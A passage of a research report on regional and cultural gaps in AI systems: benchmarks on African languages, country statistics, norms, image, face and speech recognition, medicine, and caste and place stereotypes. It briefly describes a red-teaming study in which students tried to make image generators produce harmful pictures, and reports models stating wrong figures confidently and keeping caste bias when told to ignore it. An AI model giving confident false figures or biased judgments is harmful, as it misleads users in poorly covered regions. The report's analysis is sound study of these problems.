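Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Afri-MCQA*, that language is the main obstacle. They hired native speakers in 12 African countries to collect pictures of local life and write questions about them in English and 15 African languages, about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in all. Then they compared how models did in each language.

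The smaller models were much less accurate when the question was in an African language. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a small Chinese model, fell from 49.8% correct to 31.3%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model from 2025, fell only from 78.7% to 76.3%.

Tonja and colleagues also gave the models two translated tests with no African content. One consists of exam questions, and the other tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 13 to 47 points lower in the African languages than in English on the sentence test, and 2 to 20 points lower on the cultural questions. The generally larger losses on a test of language alone suggest that the models are limited mainly by how well they understand the languages.

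But both of these figures measure the effect of changing the language. Neither compares Africa with anywhere else, so the smaller one doesn't measure missing cultural knowledge. Models' errors in English are a better guide to that, although some may come from misreading the picture. Language was the smaller problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 21% of the cultural questions wrong in English, and asking in African languages added only another 2 points. Without options to choose from, it got just 38% right in English.

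Afolabi and colleagues explain the disagreement differently, arguing that models already know most everyday culture because people write about it a lot, so they can only go wrong on the language, whereas they have never learned most official statistics. Gemini's 38% counts against this. Recognising a famous landmark is easier than explaining what a family in Malawi is cooking, so a high score on the first is weak evidence of ability on the second.

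The choice of models explains more of the difference. Most models in *Afri-MCQA* are small (2 to 7 billion parameters in the main comparison), and small models struggle with African languages whatever the subject. For the best models in both studies, language lowers accuracy only a little, far less than missing knowledge does. As models improve, the effect of language seems to shrink faster than the effect of missing knowledge, at least in languages with as much text as Yoruba or Hausa.

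### When the scoring decides the result

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), which predates *NaijaFacts*, tested 20 models from 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics for about 200 countries. The error for each answer was the gap between it and the true figure, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 100 when the true figure was 80 gave an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and about 1.5 times that for Sub-Saharan Africa, and all 20 models did worse on some regions than others.

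All of those models are now obsolete, but *NaijaFacts* suggests that newer models still have the gap. Some of the gap may have come from the choice of statistics. For example, nearly everybody in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answered "100%" would have been right about every rich country without any information about them, but badly wrong about Chad.

In a more recent study, the scoring probably had the opposite effect. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked four models for figures about AI, such as how many research papers or patents a country had produced. The models did best on Africa, answering 35.1% of questions correctly, compared with only 24.4% for Europe.

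Hung does not take this to mean that the models know more about Africa. The hardest questions, about the size of AI models and the computing power used to train them, had recorded answers for only about two dozen countries, most of them rich. The models got 1.8% of these right, which lowered rich countries' scores. Hung also thinks that counting any answer within 10% of the true figure as correct favoured countries with small numbers. This is less persuasive, because the margin allowed shrinks in proportion to the figure.

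A user could not have told the right answers from the wrong ones. The models gave a wrong figure in 71.8% of cases and answered that they did not know in fewer than 0.1%. Asking them to compare a country with its regional average reduced the share of wrong figures only from 75.9% to 67.0%. Someone who gets a precise figure for Malawi's patents from one of these models has no reason to trust it and gets no warning that it may be wrong.

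In most tests of other kinds of fact, models also do worse on poorly covered regions. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found large regional gaps in every model. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), all the models checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

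The division is not always between North and South, however. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on listing facts from Wikipedia, models did best on South America, North America and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. North American topics make up 78% of the test, so a model's overall score would hardly change if it got every question about Africa wrong.

### Manners and opinions

A visitor may want to know things about a country that no table records, such as whether it is rude to laugh on a bus or to argue at a party. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates of such norms with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate each of 15 kinds of behaviour was in ten situations.

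The models made societies look too similar, with differences between countries less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing, which people argue about in print, but 0.07 for talking, which they rarely argue about there.

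The models made larger errors about poorer societies. The correlation between error and the United Nations' Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across models. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that models know less about poor countries.

Eriksson and colleagues then accounted for how far each society's norms differed from the average of the others, and how widely its ratings were spread between the most and the least acceptable behaviour. The models' ratings were more spread out than people's, so they would tend to be less accurate where people drew milder distinctions. With both features included, most of the link to development disappeared. It was weak for three of the models and slightly reversed for GPT-5.4.

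This does not settle the cause, because development and the spread of ratings are closely correlated (0.71) and the analysis cannot cleanly separate them. The adjustment also addresses only why the errors arise. Even if a model is wrong about a society because that society's norms are unusual, people there still get the wrong advice. About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, which is a weakness, though the averages for students alone were nearly identical to those for the whole sample.

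Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, found a similar link without such an adjustment. They asked four models to predict how people in 125 countries estimate others' willingness to give money to fight climate change. The best model was off by about 5 percentage points on average, but all four did worse on countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Income alone explained between 11% and 27% of the variation in error. This only suggests that a lack of training data caused the larger errors, because nobody has checked whether opinion in those countries was harder to predict for other reasons.

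Asking models about manners in the local language helped somewhat, reducing the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 in 16 societies that Eriksson and colleagues tested. But many countries may share a language. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic.

When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, the models' ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States. Those ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. A student in Accra who asks in English how to behave at a funeral, without saying where she is, may therefore get the model's idea of American manners.

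## Errors in image recognition, speech recognition and medicine

Programs that recognise objects, faces, voices or signs of disease also learn from examples, so they can work poorly for people whom their training data barely cover. Pictures from African countries, for instance, are scarce in the collections that Basu and colleagues studied. But the camera, the light and the person who labelled a photograph or X-ray can also cause errors that look like the result of missing data but need a different remedy.

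### Household objects

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world. The collection records each household's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The version they used covered 264 homes in 54 countries, and they kept 117 kinds of object after dropping vague ones such as "most loved item". Five of the systems came from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses for each photograph, and people in the United States judged whether any of the guesses was right.

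All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with monthly incomes below $50 than in those with monthly incomes above $3,500. Accuracy was also 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

The six systems date from February 2019 and are long obsolete, but their mistakes illustrate the problem. All six labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, with guesses including cheese, cake and turmeric. For soap in a British home, the guesses included "sink" and "soap dispenser". A system may learn to recognise an object partly by its surroundings, such as a toothbrush by the bathroom around it, and many homes have no bathroom.

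Developers had also gathered most of their training pictures by searching the web for English words. DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got pictures that looked different. An Indian wedding looks very different from an American one, so a developer who searches only in English may collect many wedding pictures that include hardly any Indian weddings.

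Some of the apparent failures are faults in Dollar Street's labels, which often describe what an object is used for. Its "refrigerators" include clay pots and cool boxes, and its "toothpaste" from one Malawian home is charcoal, which some people use to clean their teeth. A test that relies on these labels marks a model wrong for correctly answering "charcoal". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to name the object in each picture and found that on average 38% of the objects did not match their labels. This figure is rough because software both named the objects and compared them with the labels, although people corrected 1,458 of the names.

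The researchers then had image models search for pictures using a description, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", instead of a name, such as "bed". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points in CLIP, the OpenAI model that developers have used to filter pictures, and by 11 points in SigLIP 2, a newer Google model. Part of the narrowing did not help poorer homes, because CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall. Using both the name and the description worked better, with clear gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones. The wording therefore explains some of the gap in this test.

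Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) avoided the labelling problem in *GeoDE* by paying more than 4,500 workers to photograph particular objects. They collected 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread about evenly over six regions, at $1.08 a picture. The table shows how often CLIP and a model trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled web pictures, named the object correctly.

| Region | Countries supplying most pictures | CLIP (%) | ImageNet model (%) |
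|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, UK | 85.8 | 69.9 |
| Central and South America | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 84.4 | 68.6 |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, UAE | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 78.7 | 62.7 |

Africa comes last for both models, but the results do not split neatly between North and South. Latin America's results are close to Europe's, while those for East Asia, which includes two of the richest countries in the table, are close to Africa's.

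Accuracy on individual objects varies much more by region than these averages do. CLIP recognised 95% of the Latin American stoves but only 67% of the East Asian ones. It recognised 88% of European fences and about 60% of those in Africa and Southeast Asia. Pictures of stoves with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia, whereas ImageNet's stoves were less varied and looked newer. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region was further from the average than chance would normally explain.

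Adding GeoDE pictures to the ImageNet training data raised accuracy on other GeoDE pictures by 20.9%, which is good evidence that missing pictures caused some of the errors. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose by 9.0%. Some of the larger gain may have come from learning GeoDE's style of photograph, since a simple program could identify which of the two collections a picture came from 96% of the time.

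### What newer image models have changed

Newer models make few errors on GeoDE but still make many on Dollar Street. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for image models trained at Google DeepMind on up to 100 billion captioned pictures from the web. The largest model got 4.8% of GeoDE wrong, and its accuracy varied by 2.7 points between regions. On Dollar Street it got 47.4% wrong, and its accuracy varied by 32.1 points between income groups.

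The two tests differ partly in their photography. GeoDE's workers had to use a phone app, light the object well and make it fill at least a quarter of the picture. Dollar Street shows darker, more cluttered homes and has labels such as "refrigerator" on a clay pot. It also records income, so it can reveal a gap between rich and poor households in the same country, which GeoDE's regional averages would hide. The 32 points cannot be compared with the 10% that DeVries and colleagues found, because the systems they tested were allowed five guesses and people judged the answers.

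Training on more web data did little to narrow the gap between richer and poorer homes on Dollar Street. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on 1 billion different pictures with models trained on 100 billion, repeating the smaller set so that both had the same amount of training. With the larger set, the income gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 in the middle one and hardly changed in the largest. They conclude that more data reduces such disparities, but on Dollar Street only the smallest model's results support this. The regional gap on GeoDE shrank in all three models.

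*SigLIP 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the Google model, similarly reported that accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2% compared with an earlier model of the same size, but the differences between income groups shrank very little or not at all. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models will handle unfamiliar pictures, found that better models were more accurate on pictures from homes at every income level, but the gains were larger for richer homes. Developers often use models of this kind to process pictures in chatbots, though the leading chatbots of late 2026 may do better than these models did alone.

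*AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested whether four chatbots that accept pictures could name the city in street photographs. They were right for 56.5% of pictures from Western countries and 37.4% of those from African countries. The gap was 9.7 percentage points for an older version of Google's Gemini and 26.8 for an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Despite these gaps, the chatbots did far better than people on a sample of the same pictures.

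### Faces

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the program reports a match. In a *false match*, the program matches photographs of two different people. In a *false non-match*, it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold causes fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Most systems use one threshold for everybody.

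Who is harmed depends on the type of error and how the system is used. When a bank's app checks that a customer is who she claims to be, a false non-match locks her out, though she can usually try again, while a false match lets a stranger into her account. When an immigration office searches its records for people applying under a second name, a false non-match lets such an applicant go undetected, while a false match can lead to an innocent applicant's detention or deportation. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

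The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests face recognition programs that companies send it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 of them on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality photographs, these rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for middle-aged adults. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3.

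The newest figures still show large differences. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) presented results for one program that compared only photographs of different men aged 20 to 35. NIST used the same threshold for every country, chosen to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. The table shows the false match rates when both men were born in the same country.

| Country of birth | One false match in about |
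|---|---|
| Poland | 24,000 comparisons |
| India | 3,700 |
| Japan | 3,700 |
| South Korea | 2,700 |
| Mexico | 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1,550 |

A Ghanaian man is about 15 times as likely as a Polish man to be falsely matched with a random compatriot of his age by face recognition software. False matches are also much more common for Japanese and South Korean men than for Polish men, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. The software hardly ever matched men from different parts of the world, so a test on randomly paired faces would miss most of the problem.

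Small false-match rates add up when a program searches a database. Suppose it compares a man with 1,000 others from his country, one at a time, and the comparisons are independent. If he is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about 48% for a Ghanaian (1 − (1 − 1/1,550)<sup>1,000</sup>) and 4% for a Pole. A real operator would choose a stricter threshold for searches, which would reduce false matches but also make the program miss more of the people it should find.

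NIST also measures searches directly, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from a database of about 350,000 people. They include a false alarm rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the program more chances to confuse them, but this can explain only a small part of the 200-fold difference. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable. A government buying such a system can ask for these figures first.

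The two kinds of error probably have different main causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists having too few faces from a group in the training data as one possible cause of false matches. The 2019 results offer some support for this, because several programs developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Their developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, although the companies keep their training data private.

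False non-matches depend much more on the quality of the photograph than false matches do. Grother and colleagues found that Black and white people had the lowest rates of false non-matches in American police photographs, which are taken under standard conditions. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Underexposure hides detail in dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height distorts the faces of very tall or short people. Better lighting would help a Ghanaian traveller whom the border gate keeps rejecting, but it would not stop a stranger who resembles him from passing as him.

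### Speech

Speech recognisers learn from recordings with transcripts, and very little of the speech in the audit by Longpre and colleagues came from institutions in Africa or South America. Researchers usually measure mistakes by the *word error rate*. If a correct transcript has *N* words, and the program replaces *S* of them, drops *D* and adds *I* that nobody spoke, then

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

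Modest differences in this rate can matter a lot in use. If errors occur independently, a program with a 5% error rate gets about 60% of ten-word sentences entirely right, while one with a 20% rate gets only 11% right. Some errors are harmless, but a farmer who asks a telephone service about a pest needs the program to recognize the pest's name. Names of local pests, villages and medicines are rare in the training data, and a program tends to replace a rare word with a common one that sounds similar. The service's chatbot then receives the wrong word and gives a sensible answer to a question the farmer didn't ask.

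Word error rates are a fair way to compare accents but a poor way to compare languages. "I love you" is one word in Zulu, *ngiyakuthanda*, so a single wrong letter makes the error rate 100%, while one wrong word in the English sentence makes it 33%. If wrong letters are counted instead, the Zulu error rate is 1 in 13, or about 8%. In Yoruba, word error rates can understate mistakes. *Ọkọ* (husband) and *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) differ only in tone, so a scoring program that removes tone marks before comparing transcripts will count one as a correct transcription of the other.

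A high error rate for speakers in Lagos also has several possible causes. The program's training data may lack recordings of Nigerian accents or of people switching between English and Pidgin, or the speakers may have been calling from a noisy street on a cheap phone. Researchers can separate these causes by having people from Lagos and London read the same sentences into the same microphone, so that any remaining difference in error rates is due to how they speak.

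### Medicine

In *AI in healthcare risks could exclude 5 billion people*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, Onuh writes that most of the health data used to train AI comes from the United States, parts of Europe and China. Onuh also cites a Deutsche Welle report that more than 80% of genetics studies include only people of European descent, who make up less than a fifth of humanity. These figures are second-hand and count studies rather than patients, but the imbalance is very large.

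Leaving groups of patients out of medical data causes different problems in each field. Programs that look for skin cancer have done worse on dark skin after training mostly on light skin, as Onuh notes, partly because the same condition can have a different colour on dark skin. In genetics, a study of Europeans cannot measure the effect of a variant that Europeans rarely carry. Many of the variants that researchers use to predict disease are only markers that tend to be inherited with the real cause, and a marker that works in one population may not work in another. Heart disease risk calculators based on Europeans and Americans can overestimate or underestimate the risk for African, South Asian or Latin American patients.

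But a program can also do worse in a new hospital because the disease is more or less common there. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays detects 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it would give these results:

| Patients with tuberculosis | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
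| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

The program is equally good at reading X-rays in both hospitals. Yet nearly all its alarms in the first would be false, while the second would send home ten times as many sick people as the first. Adding X-rays from either hospital to the training data may not change this. Comparing the share of sick patients the program finds and the share of healthy patients it flags, instead of its overall accuracy, largely removes the effect of how common the disease is.

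Equipment is harder to rule out as a cause. An older X-ray machine may produce blurred or faint pictures, much as border cameras produce poor pictures of faces. The cleanest test would be to photograph or scan the same patients with both old and new equipment, though with X-rays this exposes them to extra radiation. If the program fails only on the older machine's pictures, the patients' absence from the training data is not the cause.

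Retraining the program on local X-rays may fix the errors without revealing why they occurred. Those X-rays come from both local patients and local machines, so the program learns about both at once. A hospital that later replaces its machine could lose some of the improvement.

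## How models learn stereotypes about castes, peoples and places

A model can also misrepresent a group that appears often in its training data. Dalits belong to the castes at the bottom of India's hereditary social order, which treated them as "untouchable". If most text about them concerns poverty, sanitation work and violence, a model will learn to associate Dalits with these things, even if no sentence in the data is false. More text of the same kind will strengthen this association, which is a representational harm.

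### How word patterns become associations

A language model learns to predict the next word, so its predictions improve when it picks up patterns that make some words more likely than others. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 sentences that give an Indian engineer's surname. In 200 of them the surname is Sharma, a typically upper-caste name, and in 2 it is Valmiki, a name linked to communities forced to clean sewers and latrines. A model that gives Sharma a probability of 20% and Valmiki 0.2% will predict these sentences better than one that gives both names the same probability. In the same way, the model learns which groups appear near words for crimes and which cities appear near "beautiful" or "dangerous".

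A model can learn a stereotype even from text that opposes it. A writer who demands that cities stop sending Dalits into sewers puts "Dalit" close to "sewer", just as a writer who insults Dalits does. A large model can use the surrounding sentences to tell the two apart, but a short prompt such as "The sewage cleaner is" provides no such context.

Removing the word "Dalit" from the data would not remove the association either. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) points out that training data rarely state anyone's caste. Models infer it from surnames, places, colleges and occupations.

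Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language programs used to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers could check, for example, whether women's names were closer to words about family than to words about careers. In later tests, models filled in blanks, as in "____ is intelligent". But small changes in the wording of the prompt can change the result, and one answer does not show how consistent a model is. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model write thousands of stories and counted who appeared in them.

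### Caste and religion in 7,200 stories

The Indian government sorts citizens into four broad groups for affirmative action. The Scheduled Castes include the Dalits, and the Scheduled Tribes are communities outside the caste system. The Other Backward Classes are middle castes that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else, including Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, belongs to the General castes.

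Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, write stories about births, weddings and funerals in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. Some prompts just asked for a story, while others included the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers identified the religion or caste in each story by hand and compared the results with each state's population in the 2011 census.

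With a simple request for a story about a birth, the share of General castes exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh, with the other two states in between. For funerals, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in all four states and for all three occasions.

Requests for variety had uneven effects. When prompts asked for "another" birth story, the General castes became underrepresented in stories from Rajasthan and Odisha but remained overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh, by as much as 43 points. Hindus stayed about as overrepresented as before except in Odisha, where more of the stories were about tribal communities. Many of these stories called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe. GPT-4 Turbo also invented caste names most often for Odisha (18.2%, against 4.9% or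 less for the other states), so Odisha's more varied stories had more mistakes.

The wedding stories contained a surprise. Marriages between castes are still taboo in many Indian families, yet the model wrote about them far more often than they happen. Seth and colleagues suggest that it may have picked the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If each group *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the population, the share of mixed couples would then be

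sum over all groups of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

If people married without regard to caste in an imaginary state with 30% General castes, 50% Other Backward Classes and 20% Scheduled Castes, 62% of couples would be mixed. The model's rates were close to what the same calculation gives for the real states. It had apparently learned the names of many castes but not how strongly caste decides whom people marry.

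### What newer models do

Some of the same associations appear in later models. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin" when asked who is clever.

The Center's own July 2026 audit covered Grok, Gemini and Claude. When naming the most intelligent engineer in an office and the head of a research laboratory, all three chose upper-caste surnames, never Dalit ones. For a person doing "manual scavenging", the illegal but surviving practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok proposed the name Ramesh Valmiki. Gemini sometimes deleted the word "Dalit" when it polished a professional biography, although the person had chosen to include it. Grok was more likely to keep it.

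These examples come without counts, and some are weaker evidence than others. Gemini and Grok both named the sewage worker Rajesh Kumar, which the Center calls a generic Indian name. In another comparison, Gemini described an entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble as the Dalit founder of a sustainable packaging company, and one called Meena Sharma as a health-technology founder with venture capital. One pair of stories could differ this much by chance. Testing that would require generating hundreds of stories in which only the surname changes.

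*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides the numbers that the audit lacks. It tests models on questions about people whose group the text only hints at, through typical characteristics. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks someone is relying on an assumption. A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. In open-weight models, which anyone can download, caste had the highest average score of all the kinds of bias, at 0.60. Individual models' caste scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Two small commercial models scored lower, Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.23 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at 0.15. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

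*IndiCASA* (2025), a benchmark for India, also found that every model it tested leaned towards stereotypes. On caste, Google's Gemma-3 1B scored 17.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 32.5, where higher is worse. Caste scores were often close to social class scores, which suggests that these models treat low caste much as they treat poverty. Most of the models scored relatively low on religion. This is consistent with the stories by GPT-4 Turbo, because a model can leave Muslims out without describing them insultingly.

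A model's stereotypes can also depend on the language. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five small, older models on pairs of sentences about groups in Goa, a state on India's west coast. In the English pairs about caste, the models preferred the stereotyped sentence 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, where 50% would be chance. In Konkani, the local language, three models built for Indian languages scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. Konkani has its own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which these models may barely have learned. The shortage of Konkani data may therefore protect speakers from some stereotypes, but only because the models handle the language poorly.

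Models' ratings of possible spouses are the clearest sign that they have learned how caste works in practice. *Sima AIunty* (2026) had models rate matches from the viewpoint of someone of a given caste from a traditional family. GPT, Gemini and Llama rated partners of the same caste higher, and models generally rated Dalit partners low. GPT and Gemini also rated a higher-caste man with a lower-caste woman above the reverse, in line with Indian tradition. Describing the family as traditional encouraged such ratings, but the differences persisted when researchers told the models to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints.

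GPT-4 Turbo wrote many stories about happy inter-caste weddings but rated inter-caste couples lower. A model can evidently learn both how people write about marriage in uplifting stories and how families choose spouses, and the prompt determines which one it reproduces. A developer who checked only the stories would conclude that the model was unusually tolerant.

### Why safety training can miss caste

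Safety training is part of post-training, so it depends partly on what raters notice. A rater in the United States will probably notice an answer that gives every menial job to a Black character. The same rater may not know that Sharma and Iyer are typically Brahmin surnames, and so may not penalise an answer that gives every professor one of those names.

Testing has the same gap. Seth and colleagues cite surveys covering more than 380 papers on gender and race in language technology, while caste gets very little attention. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate argues that companies built their safety tests around American and European risks and released their models in India with almost no evaluation for caste bias. India has no binding rule requiring one.

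This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *ImplicitBBQ* found that caste bias was already high in some models when the text named the caste, with a score of 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.41 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. So the problem with these models is not only that they overlook subtle hints. The lower scores of Claude and Gemini suggest that some developers' training does reduce caste bias, whether or not they intended it to. To test the explanation properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without examples about caste.

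Safety training can also miss stereotypes that contain no insult. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot complete two stories for 12 names that suggest different South African communities. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, the poor areas to which apartheid confined Black people, and to have families who had sacrificed for them and placed their hopes in them. Schalk, an Afrikaner, had a university bursary and a timetable for the coming year. The stories about Black characters were sympathetic and often well written, which makes it hard for a rater to object to the pattern.

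McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive. They had eight stories for each name, 96 in all, and knew the names when they interpreted the stories. They also submitted the name Sioux McKenna to ChatGPT twice. The first story was about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. The second, generated while McKenna was logged in to her own account, was about a South African academic drinking rooibos tea. The model may therefore rely on stereotypes mainly when a name is all the information it has.

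### Ranking countries by their people

The largest audit of stereotypes about places is *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026). Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million English queries to GPT-4o mini, then a cheap OpenAI model. Each query named two places and told the model it had to pick the better one on some quality, for example which country had smarter people or better bread. The queries covered 311 qualities, and the places included 197 countries, the states of Brazil and the United States, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

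The researchers submitted each pair of places twice, in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if it was rejected both times. If the two answers differed, neither place's score changed, so a model that always picked the first name would produce no ranking. With 197 countries, each quality took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries.

Kerche and colleagues sort the results into five types of bias:

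| Type | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text in English and from rich countries is easiest to collect | Much of Africa ranks low for "artsy" people |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank high for "smarter" and Chad ranks last |
| Averaging | The model condenses many accounts into one familiar one | Iran ranks first for poetry |
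| Trope | The model repeats shallow clichés | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because people count start-ups and venture capital |

The pattern also held within countries. São Paulo ranked far above the northern Brazilian states of Amazonas and Maranhão for having "smarter" people, and neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents ranked higher for having beautiful people.

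The causes in the table are interpretations, because Kerche and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training data and did not compare their rankings with any other statistics. Some of the explanations are also too flexible to predict how a country will rank. Kerche and colleagues attribute both Iran's first place in poetry and Western Sahara's last place for musicians to scarce data, which they say let one famous association dominate in Iran's case. Repeating the queries in Persian or Arabic would be a better test of whether the language of the data matters.

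### What forced choices can show

One of the qualities in the audit is how smelly a country's people are. Nobody can measure this, so there is no correct ranking to compare with the model's. The model's choices can still show the direction of its bias. If it did not associate intelligence with particular countries, it would not rate rich countries as more intelligent so consistently.

The rankings cannot show how strong the model's preferences are. The audit's temperature setting raised each word's probability to the tenth power, which made the model favour likely words much more strongly. A 55/45 preference becomes 88/12, and a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2. Chad could therefore lose nearly every comparison even if the model only slightly preferred each alternative. The model could also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, an inconsistency that a single scale cannot represent.

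The audit's rankings came from forcing the model to choose, which ordinary users rarely do. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT on its website which country was best, it gave a long answer with several criteria, although the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. The rankings are therefore better evidence of the model's associations than of the answers people get. Those associations might still affect a user who wants help choosing where to invest or travel, but the audit did not test this.

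Kerche and colleagues chose the small model because its answers differed from those of the larger GPT-4o in only 3% of cases. They checked this on one question, which asked which country is more friendly to LGBTQ+ people. Countries' laws provide some evidence for answering that question, so the two models may agree less on questions about vibes or beauty.

### Is this bias impossible to correct?

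Kerche and colleagues conclude that bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI rather than a "correctable anomaly". They argue that training data will keep reflecting centuries in which Europe and North America did most of the documenting, and that companies gain little from answers that account for local detail. But they did not test any fixes, so their audit cannot show that fixes don't work.

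About 16% of Kerche and colleagues' comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for questions about stupidity and ugliness, and least common for questions about safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that post-training caused the difference. If so, developers have reduced models' crudest judgments about people but not their judgments about whole societies. Bias also varies widely between models. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama-3.3-70B's bias score on hidden caste cues is almost five times that of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

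A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. No collection of text describes every place from every viewpoint, and a question such as who is more beautiful has no unbiased answer that a model could be trained to give. The best correction may be for the model to decline to answer. Kerche and colleagues themselves recommend measures such as paying to digitise local archives, which they expect to reduce harm without removing its causes.

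### What local people saw in generated images

Image generators learn associations from captioned pictures, and people who do not know a place may not notice what is wrong with a picture of it. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Cape Coast in Ghana and Kano in Nigeria. After training workshops, more than 500 students tried to make image generators fail, an exercise called red teaming. Several models together produced 12 pictures for each prompt, and the students submitted 26,139 pictures they considered harmful and explained why.

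The researchers compared the students' prompts with those from an earlier online contest, in which an estimated 57% of participants came from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both sets. A larger share of the contest prompts included a culturally specific term (74% against 58%), but those often concerned art. The students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social relations.

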